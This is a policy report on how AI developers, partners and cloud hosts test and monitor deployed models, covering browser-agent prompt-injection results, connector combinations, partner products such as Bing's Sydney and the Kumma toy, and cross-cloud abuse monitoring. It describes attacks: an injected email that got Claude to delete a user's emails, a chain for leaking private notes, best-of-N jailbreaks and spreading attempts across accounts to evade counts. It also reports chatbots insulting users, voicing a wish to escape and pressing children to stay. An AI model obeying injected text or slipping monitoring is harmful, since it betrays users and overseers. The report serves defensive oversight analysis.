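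The first stage, in August 2025, was a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new defences, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the security team told Claude to delete the user's emails, and it did. The new defences lowered the overall success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields invisible to a person, they lowered the rate from 35.7% to 0%.

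Anthropic ran these tests in a mode where Claude acted without asking the user. By default, the pilot version asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data, which should have stopped some attacks. Anthropic also blocked some types of website, including financial services, and advised users to avoid medical and legal sites. Even so, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release a browser agent without completely reliable protection.

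Anthropic said that before widening access it would test more kinds of attack and get the success rates "much closer to zero". It set no number, so outsiders could not tell in advance when the extension would qualify. In November 2025, Anthropic compared the pilot's defences with improved ones, using an automated attacker that combined many techniques known to work. By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting an attack success rate below 0.08% for the extension with Claude Opus 4.8 on internal tests of this type.

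Later in 2026, the extension became available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the test developed for the pilot succeeded against three newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with a harder one that uses attacks collected by professional testers.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Successful attacks |
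|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude without the new defences | 23.6% |
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude with the new defences | 11.2% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Fable 5 with current safeguards | 0.3% |

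The rows for Opus 4.5 show how quickly a launch test can go out of date. The best defences of November 2025 hardly helped against the newer attacks, and about one attack in six succeeded. The attackers had improved, so results could worsen without any change to the model or the extension. A developer that tested such a product only once would have kept quoting an outdated figure.

Currently, "probes" scan what Claude reads for likely injections and warn it to be suspicious. A separate classifier then compares Claude's next action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match. By default, this classifier has replaced the user's approval of each action, although users can switch manual approval back on. The general release therefore gave the extension to many more people and let it do more by itself.

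A success rate of 0.3% may still matter when attackers can easily try many times. With 1,000 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. Real attempts would seldom be independent, and most would be weaker than those of professional testers. Anthropic also found that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. Still, the risk from repeated attempts explains why it continues to look for new attacks after general release.

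### Can reviewers catch risks from combined tools?

Reviewing tools one at a time catches some of the ways one connector can interfere with another. Iqbal and colleagues found 12 plugins that could take over requests meant for another plugin, and 14 that could capture requests on an entire topic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now forbid descriptions that steer the model towards or away from other tools. A reviewer can enforce this rule by reading a tool's description, without installing any other tools.

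Dangers that arise from tools working exactly as described are much harder to catch. Willison, writing about EchoLeak, identified three ingredients that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send information out. Different connectors can supply each one. For example, a user might give the AI assistant Alder one connector for her private notes, another that reads web pages and a third that posts to a discussion forum. An attacker could then use a web page to tell Alder to post the notes, even though each connector might deserve its approval.

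One hundred connectors form 4,950 possible pairs, so reviewers can't try every combination. In its submission procedure, OpenAI asks authors to test their plugin with sample data but doesn't ask them to try it alongside others.

A directory could use its labels to find risky combinations, but the current labels aren't quite suited to this. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a tool that searches a user's mailbox counts as read-only and may count as confined to a private account, so it could be labeled correctly and still appear low-risk. Yet a mailbox contains both private information and a lot of text from strangers, which are two of Willison's three ingredients. EchoLeak began with Copilot reading an email. If tools that bring in text written by outsiders had a separate label, an app could ask for confirmation before the model sends anything out after using one.

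A developer can also remove one of the ingredients, as OpenAI did when it left memory out of ChatGPT agent. This protects users against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but they lose a useful feature. Anthropic's action classifier doesn't require removing features. It checks each action as it happens, whichever tools led up to it, so it is better suited to unforeseen combinations than a review before listing. Its published results come from the browser extension, though, and a directory operator who wanted to rely on it would have to test it with several connectors switched on at once.

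## Who checks a product that a partner builds on the model?

A connector adds one tool to an existing app, but a partner builds a whole product around the model. The partner writes the model's instructions, chooses the filters and finds the users. Usually, the developer tests the model and writes rules for its use, and the partner designs and tests the product. If the partner breaks the rules, the developer can suspend its access.

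A product needs tests of both the underlying model and the finished application, as Microsoft (2023) explained in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Attacking the model shows what it can do and how people might misuse it, while attacking the application shows which failures remain after its builders have added instructions and filters. Testers should also repeat each attack, because a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Microsoft has had a team for this work since 2018, but the homework company that built on Alder may have nobody whose job is to attack its app.

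### What developers require of partners

OpenAI's usage policies require companies that deploy its models to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to "age-inappropriate content, such as graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content". Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) quoted these rules in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, after asking OpenAI what it thought of other firms using its models in children's products. OpenAI told them that it also gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for breaches of its policies. They could not establish whether companies have to use those tools.

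The quoted rules require a result but don't specify any tests. A toymaker has to decide how many test conversations to run, how long they should last and what age of child to imitate. If it ran none, OpenAI might not find out until somebody complained.

OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet toys for children as young as three appear to run on them. The toys comply with that limit only if the toymaker, not the child, counts as the user. In that case, the limit protects a ten-year-old who opens ChatGPT but not one who talks to a toy running on the same model.

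Anthropic's rules have been more specific. Its own Claude app is for adults, but in 2024 it began letting companies build products for minors if they took certain precautions. Its guidelines listed age checks, content filters, monitoring, and material to teach young users how to use AI safely. Companies also had to obey children's privacy law and state publicly that they met the requirements. Anthropic said it would audit these products periodically and could cut off companies that repeatedly fell short.

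An auditor can check whether an app has an age check and a filter more quickly than they can judge whether it keeps minors safe, which takes a lot of conversations. But a company can take every precaution on a list and still sell a product that fails in a way the list doesn't cover. Contracts with partners matter more because the law places few duties on most of them.

### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft and OpenAI had a much stricter arrangement than most partners do. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up a review process in 2021 for their joint Deployment Safety Board. A model that reached a capability threshold they had defined needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented in detail for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed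 how the model worked inside each product, with that product's safeguards in place.

Microsoft described that process in October 2023, but reporting from inside OpenAI describes occasions when it broke down. In winter 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises both claims from a book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal.

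Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a similar account in The New Yorker in April 2026. As another director, Tasha McCauley, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that people had "completely ignored" it. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *OpenAI #16* and judges the article mostly fair, though written in a style that makes events look suspicious. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of the same investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

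Microsoft has changed its account. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some staff believed Microsoft had put a newer GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam Online. The evidence that Microsoft lacked approval for the tests comes from the two journalistic accounts.

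Neither account claims that the unapproved test injured anyone, but it damaged the review process. Microsoft owned the search engine and the cloud behind it, so it was technically able to run the test without the board's approval. OpenAI's directors, who might have objected, learned about the test from an employee in passing.

Users in India also complained about Bing's chatbot, then called Sydney, more than two months before its international launch. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta posted a conversation on Microsoft's support forum in which the chatbot called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed" and said that nobody would believe a complaint. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they closely resembled what other users saw the following February. Another forum user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely.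 The customer service representative who answered wasn't sure whether the post was about Bing, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*.

The evidence doesn't establish that the unapproved GPT-4 test caused these complaints. Microsoft said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and Gupta may have been talking to one of those models. Whichever model it was, Microsoft had a written warning about the product's behaviour and didn't act on it. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's web services, first said that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

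Microsoft tested the product before opening it to a limited group in February 2023. According to its 2023 paper, Microsoft worked with OpenAI to attack the model extensively, then ran many rounds of attacks on the application. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, to look for unintended harm. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

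Within days of the launch, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape from the search engine and it loved him. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". He was partly right, because no test team can imitate everything that a large public will try. But Gupta had found very similar behavior outside the lab the previous November, and testers can easily hold longer conversations.

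Jordi Ribas, who led Microsoft's search team, said that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend". Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Bing also began politely ending conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. In October 2023 Microsoft still listed limits on the number of exchanges among Bing's safeguards.

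The limited launch let Microsoft find a serious fault and change the product before opening it to everybody. The earlier trial in India should have served the same purpose, but Microsoft's staff evidently didn't read the forum closely enough.

### Snapchat's My AI

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI, built on OpenAI's technology, at the end of February 2023. That same week, OpenAI stopped reviewing API customers' products before launch. Paying subscribers got My AI first, and in April Snap opened it to all users, many of whom were between 13 and 17.

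Problems with My AI's answers appeared quickly. In March, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, told the chatbot that he was 15 and planning a birthday party, and it advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Snap later made the chatbot take account of users' ages, using the birth dates they enter when they join Snapchat. Snap had those dates from the start, but a test of OpenAI's model alone would not have shown whether Snap gave them to the model.

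British law requires a company to assess the risks to people's personal data before starting any processing likely to put them at high risk. Snap carried out an assessment of My AI before launch. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued a preliminary enforcement notice, having provisionally found that Snap had not adequately considered the risks of generative AI, particularly to children. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI from British users until it completed an adequate assessment.

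Snap reviewed the risks of its My AI chatbot more thoroughly, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without issuing an enforcement notice. The regulator was satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law and that Snap had put suitable protections in place. It also warned other companies to assess such risks before bringing products to market.

The ICO was judging how Snap handled personal data, not whether My AI's answers suited a 13-year-old. Its preliminary notice was not a final finding that Snap had broken the law, and its decision to close the case did not mean that the first assessment had been good enough. Still, the regulator could act because the law required Snap to write an assessment before launch. An official could read it, find what was missing and ask for more. OpenAI's instruction to keep minors safe, as quoted, does not require a document that a reviewer could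 ask for. The improved assessment came too late for people already using My AI, including teenagers in Britain who had used it for months.

### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear with a speaker zipped inside, sold by FoloToy and shipped from China. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could choose other models through a web page. Murray and colleagues bought it and three other talking toys for a total of $494. One of the toys, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested.

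The researchers set the user's age to five on two of the toys; the third, Kumma, had no age setting. They asked all three about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs, violence and religion, and tried mature topics in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also examined privacy, parental controls and what the toys did when a child wanted to stop playing.

| Toy | Marketed for | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Mature topics in longer conversations |
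|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Ages 3 to 12 | Plastic bags | Still refused to discuss weapons |
| Miko 3 | Ages 5 to 10 | Plastic bags and matches | Kept little or nothing from one prompt to the next |
| FoloToy's Kumma | No stated age | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed many sexually explicit topics |

Kumma often told the child to ask an adult but gave the information anyway. When the researchers switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. On GPT-4o, it usually answered a brief question about a mature topic with a little information, then changed the subject. In longer conversations, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself, including role play between teachers and students.

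Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the questions they asked. The toys' answers also varied between attempts, and the researchers present a sample without estimating how often each kind occurred. The tests therefore show that Kumma could hold these conversations, but not how likely a child was to hear one. That possibility is enough to justify taking a teddy bear off sale while the maker finds out how likely it is.

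The other two toys may also use OpenAI's models. Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's information, and Miko's website mentions "GPT" in connection with a sister product. If both toys do use OpenAI's models, the difference in results is probably due largely to what each toymaker built around the model. For example, Miko 3 seemed to treat most prompts as the start of a new conversation. When a researcher told it his favourite colour and then asked it to name the colour, it couldn't. This makes the toy a duller companion, but also gives conversations little chance to drift towards sex. Neither company says exactly which models it uses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

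Some of the faults came from parts of the toy that a developer's test of the model would never cover. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game to a supposed five-year-old, although the language model was responding sensibly to the words it received. Miko 3 also sometimes discouraged the researchers from leaving. In one exchange it said it would feel "very sad" if they went away, which a filter for sexual or violent content would not catch.

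The report came out on 13 November 2025. A day later, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025), and FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear. In an email to supporters, PIRG wrote that FoloToy had suspended sales of all its AI toys. Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit. It was on sale again by December, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks.

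Reports differ on which model Kumma used after its return, and on whether OpenAI made it. This matters because FoloToy might have got the better results by adding a filter, rewriting the instructions or changing the model, and if they came from a new model, another switch could undo them. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, so parents couldn't tell what FoloToy had to fix before OpenAI would work with it again.

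OpenAI could also achieve only a limited amount by cutting FoloToy off, because the toy offered a choice of models. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, but the instructions for lighting a match had come from Mistral's model. Only FoloToy, or a shop or regulator with power over its sales, could take the whole toy off the market.

### Where the checks failed

In each case a company could have prevented the problem or found it sooner, but it was not always the same company, and more testing of the model would not always have helped.

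| Case | Could tests of the model alone have found the problem? | Check on the product before release | Who could have stopped the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No, the problem was a missing approval | Joint review not completed | Microsoft, by waiting for the joint board |
| Bing, February 2023 | Partly, through long conversations | Many rounds of testing by Microsoft | Microsoft, which OpenAI had urged to go slowly |
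| My AI, 2023 | No, the data risks depended on Snap's app and its users | Snap's own risk assessment | Snap |
| Kumma, 2025 | Partly, through long conversations | Left to FoloToy | FoloToy, or OpenAI by withholding its model |

Bing and Kumma had much the same weakness in long conversations, nearly three years apart. Ribas described it in February 2023, and in August 2025 OpenAI stated that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. Microsoft had already shown by then that a product could limit the problem by capping the number of turns, but FoloToy sold Kumma, a bear that would talk to a child for an hour.

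The developer knew about the weakness and the partner could have designed around it, so the failure was mostly in the handover between them. OpenAI could have turned the warning into a condition of access for children's products, requiring toymakers to cap the length of conversations or show that their safeguards still held after an hour. This would be easier to enforce than a general duty to keep minors safe and would cost toymakers very little.

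Product tests would probably have caught Kumma's faults, since a consumer group found them by testing a handful of toys. But Bing embarrassed Microsoft within days, even though Microsoft had specialist testers, a joint review with the developer and a second review of its own. A developer that insisted on product tests would prevent many failures by careless partners, but it would also need to make sure that even careful partners read their users' complaints.

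The India test was a failure of authority, because Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval and, reportedly, over OpenAI's objection. OpenAI could not easily punish Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in it and supplied the computers it used to train its models. With FoloToy, OpenAI acted within a day. The power to suspend access is therefore likely to work best against small companies, even though a large partner's product reaches far more people.

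The developer's monitoring did not raise the public alarm in any of these cases. Users and a journalist exposed Bing's faults, a journalist and a regulator exposed My AI's, and a consumer group exposed Kumma's. These cases may understate how much developers catch, because a company that quietly cuts off a bad customer leaves no public record. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing how many API customers it suspends each year and what first alerted it to them.

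### Which products a developer could test

Developers can fairly reply that they have too many customers to test every product. Suppose Alder's developer has 100,000 companies on its API, and that testing one product takes a specialist two days. If each specialist works 220 days a year, the developer would need about 900 of them to test every product once in a year. Many of the products would be invoice sorters and search boxes that could do little harm, and many of the others would have changed before the testing was finished.

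Testing a random sample would be much cheaper. If the developer tested 500 products a year and 2% of all products had a serious fault, it should expect to find about ten faulty ones. It would learn roughly how common such faults were and which kinds to warn partners about. But sampling would do little to deter a careless partner, which would face a one-in-200 chance of being tested in any year, and it would leave nearly 2,000 faulty products undiscovered.

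The developer would do better to concentrate on products whose failures would hurt people most. If 1,000 of the 100,000 products were for children, nine or ten specialists could spend two days testing each of them every year. That would usually be long enough to find a fault like Kumma's. If a toy went wrong in one long conversation out of ten, a tester who held 20 such conversations would have an 88% chance of finding the fault, assuming the conversations were independent.

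To choose these products, the developer has to know what its customers are building. It could ask them when they open an account, and check their answers against the instructions they send to the model. A company that makes a talking bear, for example, will normally tell the model that it is a bear talking to a child. This check would work badly where the developer can't see the traffic, as with some products that customers build through a cloud reseller or that military contractors run on closed networks.

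Microsoft already sorts its own teams' products by what they are for. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines "sensitive uses" as those that could significantly affect people, for example their physical safety, human rights or opportunities in life. This category can include a children's toy, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover. A team whose product has a sensitive use has to notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and go through additional governance steps. In 2023 Microsoft was also arranging for a team independent of the product groups to attack every generative AI product it classed as high risk.

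A developer has less control over a customer than Microsoft has over its own staff, but it can set conditions on access. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law and medicine before it reaches the person concerned. That wouldn't work for a talking teddy bear, because no adult can approve each sentence before the child hears it. The maker of such a product has to do most of the checking before selling it.

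OpenAI reviews ChatGPT plugins before listing them. It no longer reviews products that toymakers build with its models through the API, even toys for five-year-olds. OpenAI has a commercial reason for the difference, since a plugin appears inside its own product and a bad one damages its name, but a child's safety doesn't depend on which company's brand is on the toy.

Checks like these would delay small companies, some of which make useful products for children. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. Partners might also treat the developer's approval as a substitute for their own testing, or advertise it as a guarantee. The developer could reduce both problems by having the partner run the tests and submit signed results, then repeating a sample of the tests itself. A small toymaker could run its tests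 in a few days.

Approval would also have to specify the model and the main settings. If it covered Kumma on GPT-4o with ten-turn conversations, FoloToy could not add Mistral Large to the menu or let the bear talk for an hour without testing it again. The same record would help after a suspension, because the developer could publish what the company had to change, and on which model, to regain access.

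## Do safeguards and monitoring follow a model onto someone else's platform?

When the bank bought Alder from a cloud reseller, it got the refusals that the developer had trained into the model. It did not necessarily get the filters and monitoring that the developer runs on its own API, or the staff who suspend abusive customers there. The reseller may run its own versions of these or do without them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each divide the work differently, and on Microsoft's cloud the division also depends on whose model the customer picks.

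### Who does what on each platform

A developer that offers a model through its own API controls nearly every safeguard outside the customer's product. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI keeps neither once it has processed a request. If OpenAI needs to investigate a severe risk, it can withdraw that privilege for particular models after telling the customer in writing. Its staff can then read whatever is flagged by its classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious.

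On Bedrock, the developer sees much less. AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that belong to the Bedrock team and that the developer can't access. According to the October 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps traffic to OpenAI's proprietary models for up to 30 days if a classifier has flagged it. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which belong to Anthropic's most capable generally available model family, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS shares none of this text with OpenAI or Anthropic. It can suspend a customer who breaks its terms or the developer's, or who doesn't answer its questions.

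Google's Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, applies separate rules to what it calls "Advanced AI" from other developers. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* puts every version of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this group. Google logs all prompts and responses to these models for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer run automated tools to look for abuse. Google employees may read flagged prompts, and Google can suspend the customer. For most other models from outside developers, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default.

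Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of models, handles OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differently. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, with no connection to OpenAI's own services, and does not give OpenAI access to prompts or responses. Microsoft runs the filters, and its authorised employees may read a sample of suspicious traffic. When a customer picks Claude, however, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, as Microsoft explained when it made Claude generally available on Foundry. Claude customers accept Anthropic's terms, and in April 2026 Microsoft was passing their contact details and usage volumes to Anthropic.

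The table compares these arrangements for the newest models. The last row is an inference from who operates the software.

| | Developer's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Agent Platform | Foundry, OpenAI's models | Foundry, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets customers | The developer, mainly for exemptions | AWS; the developer has a say on zero retention | Google; the developer approves zero retention | Microsoft, for reduced monitoring | Anthropic, for zero retention on Fable |
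| Who runs the filters | The developer | AWS, with Anthropic's classifiers also covering Fable | Google and the developer | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who keeps and reads logs | The developer | AWS | Google; accounts differ on Anthropic's access | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who can cut off a customer | The developer | AWS | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic, or Microsoft through the account |
| When new safeguards arrive | When the developer switches them on | When AWS installs them | When Google or the developer installs them | When Microsoft installs them | When Anthropic switches them on |

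Most of the vetting applies to customers who want something unusual, such as zero retention or a model with fewer restrictions. Amazon, for example, offers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber only to eligible customers.

The host can also add a check that the developer could not have run at launch. If a customer fine-tunes one of OpenAI's models on Foundry, Microsoft automatically tests the result for harmful responses and records whether it is fit to deploy. A customer's modified model may therefore get closer attention from Microsoft than it would under OpenAI's safety framework alone.

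### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about other clouds

Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. They include safeguards against misuse and security measures against the theft of model weights. The misuse safeguards rely mainly on classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous information. In a separate report on these safeguards, Anthropic also described more powerful "offline" classifiers, which look for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after they have happened. Other measures in the report include rewards for people who report jailbreaks, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and manual vetting of users whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers.

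Anthropic has maintained that it makes no exceptions to ASL-3 for cloud environments, but some safeguards transfer better than others. A classifier that checks each request can work on any cloud that installs it. An offline classifier needs stored conversations, and as late as April 2026 AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* ruled out storing prompts or responses, sharing them with developers or letting people read them. AWS might pass on anonymised figures from its own classifiers, which could have shown Anthropic that suspicious requests were rising, but not what anyone had asked.

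The security measures also depend on the host. They include limits on how much data can leave a system and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Anthropic can impose these on its own staff and machines, but it has to rely on AWS to do the equivalent in a Bedrock account that Anthropic can't enter.

Anthropic became more explicit about safeguards on other companies' platforms in June 2026, when it released Fable 5. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic lists models whose abilities call for extra safeguards and promises that "these policies follow the model" onto Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry. The main policy is to keep prompts and responses for at least 30 days. Some customers are temporarily exempt from this, but Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to them.

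OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is less clear about other clouds. Five days later, AWS announced the model's release on Bedrock in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on the model alone, without the filters it uses in production. In one automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in outside content, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. Since that resistance comes from training, AWS customers should get it too.

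It is unclear whether OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour follows Astra onto other companies' platforms. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it has added this monitoring to all tool-using work "involved in our external deployment of Astra", but doesn't mention Bedrock or Azure. A copy of Astra that Amazon runs could count as part of either company's deployment. If the monitoring does cover Bedrock, AWS presumably has to run it and respond to problems such as an agent deleting files, because AWS doesn't share customers' text with OpenAI.

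OpenAI normally keeps 30 days of full logs for its own API, so if it discovers a new kind of attack, it can search them for earlier examples. AWS keeps only the OpenAI traffic that a classifier has flagged, so it can't go back and find attacks that the classifier missed.

### What a single request can't show

Banks and hospitals often insist that a supplier keep none of their data. This protects their clients, but it means the supplier can only judge each request by itself. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons why that isn't enough. One is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping that one will work. The other is larger operations, such as espionage or extortion campaigns, that become visible only across many requests.

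Suppose a filter stops 99% of the variations on a dangerous request. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 99% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^500), but the filter will block about 495 of them. If the host suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker's chance falls to about 18%.

To do this, the host needs only a count of blocked requests for each account, much like the classifier figures AWS was already using in April. It doesn't need to keep any text, so best-of-N attacks from one account are a rather weak argument for storing everyone's conversations.

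The case for comparing requests across accounts is stronger when no single request looks dangerous. An attacker might use one account to ask which software a company's mail server runs, another to get help with a script that tests logins, and a third to request a polite email about an overdue invoice. A filter could reasonably allow all three requests. Only someone who can compare their text and link the accounts will see preparations for a break-in. An attacker can also evade a simple per-account count by spreading 500 attempts over 25 accounts.

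Misuse is even harder to notice when it is spread over several clouds. AWS sees what happens on Bedrock, and Microsoft sees what happens to OpenAI's models on Foundry. The developer is the only company with a stake in both platforms, but it can't read the text from either.

Anthropic tried to get that text. For the launch of Fable 5 in June, AWS told customers to switch on a setting that let Bedrock keep their data and share it with Anthropic, which required human review. There was no alternative setting, and InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that data from every earlier Claude model had stayed inside AWS. By October, AWS's *Data retention* described the sharing setting as a leftover that no longer shared anything, and AWS staff were carrying out the review that Anthropic requires.

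This compromise keeps a bank's data with a company it already trusts with its records. But the people reading suspicious conversations work for the reseller, and may know less than Anthropic about how attackers approach Claude. They also see only the part of an attack that runs through Bedrock.

Anthropic and Google give conflicting accounts of where retained data goes on Google's platform, which matters to customers such as hospitals. Anthropic tells customers that the data stays with Google. Google Cloud tells them that to use Fable 5, they must let Google share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. One of these statements may be out of date, as the AWS setting was, or Anthropic's tools may analyse the data without moving it.

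Customers have rejected models over such terms. In June, Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow use of Claude through Foundry because Anthropic's safeguards could send flagged content outside Azure for review. A rule that catches more misuse may therefore push careful customers towards older models or other suppliers, but do little to deter criminals who use other people's accounts.

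Both developers are now trying to monitor text that their staff can't read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use this information to act against an account, but it can't check for itself whether the alert was a mistake.

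Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes something similar, and promises equivalent controls on all three clouds. Anthropic's software analyses logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts directly to the customer. This should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees, since the customer wants to stop both, but it would work badly if the customer were misusing the model. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing who is eligible, and it designed the system with more than a hundred established companies, including some of America's largest banks.

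The new system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, AWS is giving eligible Bedrock customers zero retention on Fable until 31 December 2026. Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention because it thought checking requests one at a time was not enough for models this capable. For these customers, it has gone back to checking requests individually for a few months.

Google Cloud makes a further exception for one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google logs the model's use, but by default its staff can't read the logs of customers on a negotiated master agreement, who tend to be large organisations. Google's rules for Claude Fable and Astra have no such exemption, although a developer can approve zero retention for particular projects. A cloud company may therefore monitor another developer's model more closely than its own.

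Microsoft lets some customers of OpenAI's models on Azure opt out of human review, but warns that such exceptions may make its detection of abuse less accurate.

### Storm-2139

A criminal case on Azure shows how much can depend on the company hosting a model. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that API keys, the passwords that programs use, were being used to generate images that broke its rules. Its investigators found that the keys had been stolen from paying customers. SecurityWeek reported that a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 had collected exposed credentials from public sources and used them to get into AI services, including OpenAI's models on Azure. The group altered what the services would do, then sold access along with instructions for making forbidden content. Many of the images were sexual depictions of celebrities who had not consented.

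Microsoft sorted those involved into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. It sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the case in January 2025.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, published on 27 February 2025, named the main developers of the tools. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, they were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record reported that Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names. These were allegations in a civil suit, and the suit did not stop anyone from writing similar tools.

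Stricter vetting of new customers would probably not have prevented the scheme, because the accounts belonged to legitimate businesses. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* described leaked keys from "multiple" customers, so each customer would have seen only part of the abuse. Microsoft could compare activity across all of them and cancel the keys. As the owner of the service, it also had grounds to go to court.

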